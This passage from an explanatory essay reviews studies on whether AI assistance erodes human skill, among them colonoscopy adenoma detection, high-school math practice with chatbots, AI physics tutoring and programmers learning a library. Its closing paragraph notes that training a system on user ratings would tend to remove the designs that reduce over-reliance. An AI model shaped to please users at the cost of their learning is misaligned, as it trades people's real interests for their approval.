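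The before-and-after comparison wasn't randomized, however. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so tired or hurried doctors could explain the drop. One of the study's own figures supports his doubt, because even with the program, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. That could mean that the patients or the workload had changed, or that the doctors had begun to search less carefully and the program only partly made up for it. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget how to recognize an adenoma, so a change in attention seems more plausible than a loss of knowledge. It would help to separate the two if researchers ran a trial in which they took the program away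 again and measured whether detection recovered.

### Answers or hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment on a related question. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four sessions in late 2023. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version of that chatbot. After each session, the students took an exam without any help.

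| | Practice problems, against the control group | Exam without help, against the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | No significant difference |

A school that measured only the practice problems would have judged both chatbots very successful. Students with the ordinary chatbot didn't believe they had learned less, so asking them might not have revealed the harm either. This is a problem for the endorsement test, because people can't object to a loss they don't know about.

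The ordinary chatbot also answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, so some of the damage may have come from wrong explanations and not from copying. Models in 2026 make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would remove one source of harm but also make copying more rewarding. The experiment covered only one school, and it tested students soon after practice, so it can't show whether the loss lasts.

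The tutoring version is the most useful part of the study for designers. It had the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes for each problem, and was instructed to give hints instead of full answers. This prevented the harm, but students still did no better on the exam than the control group. The tutor was both more accurate and less likely to give full answers, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

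A more elaborate tutor has done better. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave 194 physics students at Harvard one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor that took them through prepared solutions a step at a time. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. They were unusually able and motivated, so the result may not carry over to a reluctant fifteen-year-old, and they were tested soon afterwards, so the learning may not have lasted. But the study does show that AI help doesn't have to reduce learning.

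Adults learning on the job can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and they didn't finish the work significantly faster. Assisted programmers who asked for explanations as well as code tended to score higher, but they chose to work that way, so they may simply have been more interested in learning.

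The strongest reply to all these studies is that people often don't need the skill they lose. Most drivers can't navigate by the stars and don't need to, and a hospital that always has a reliable detection program might sensibly care only about how well doctors do with it. This argument assumes that the program stays available and works well with the person. It is much weaker when the person is there to catch the program's errors, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment were, because catching errors requires the skill that person is losing. It hardly applies to students, who do practice problems to build the skill.

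Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to commit to an answer before the program showed its own, while others had to wait for its suggestion or ask to see it. People were less likely to accept wrong advice with these designs than when the program simply showed its advice with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a developer who trained or selected the system on user ratings would tend to remove them.
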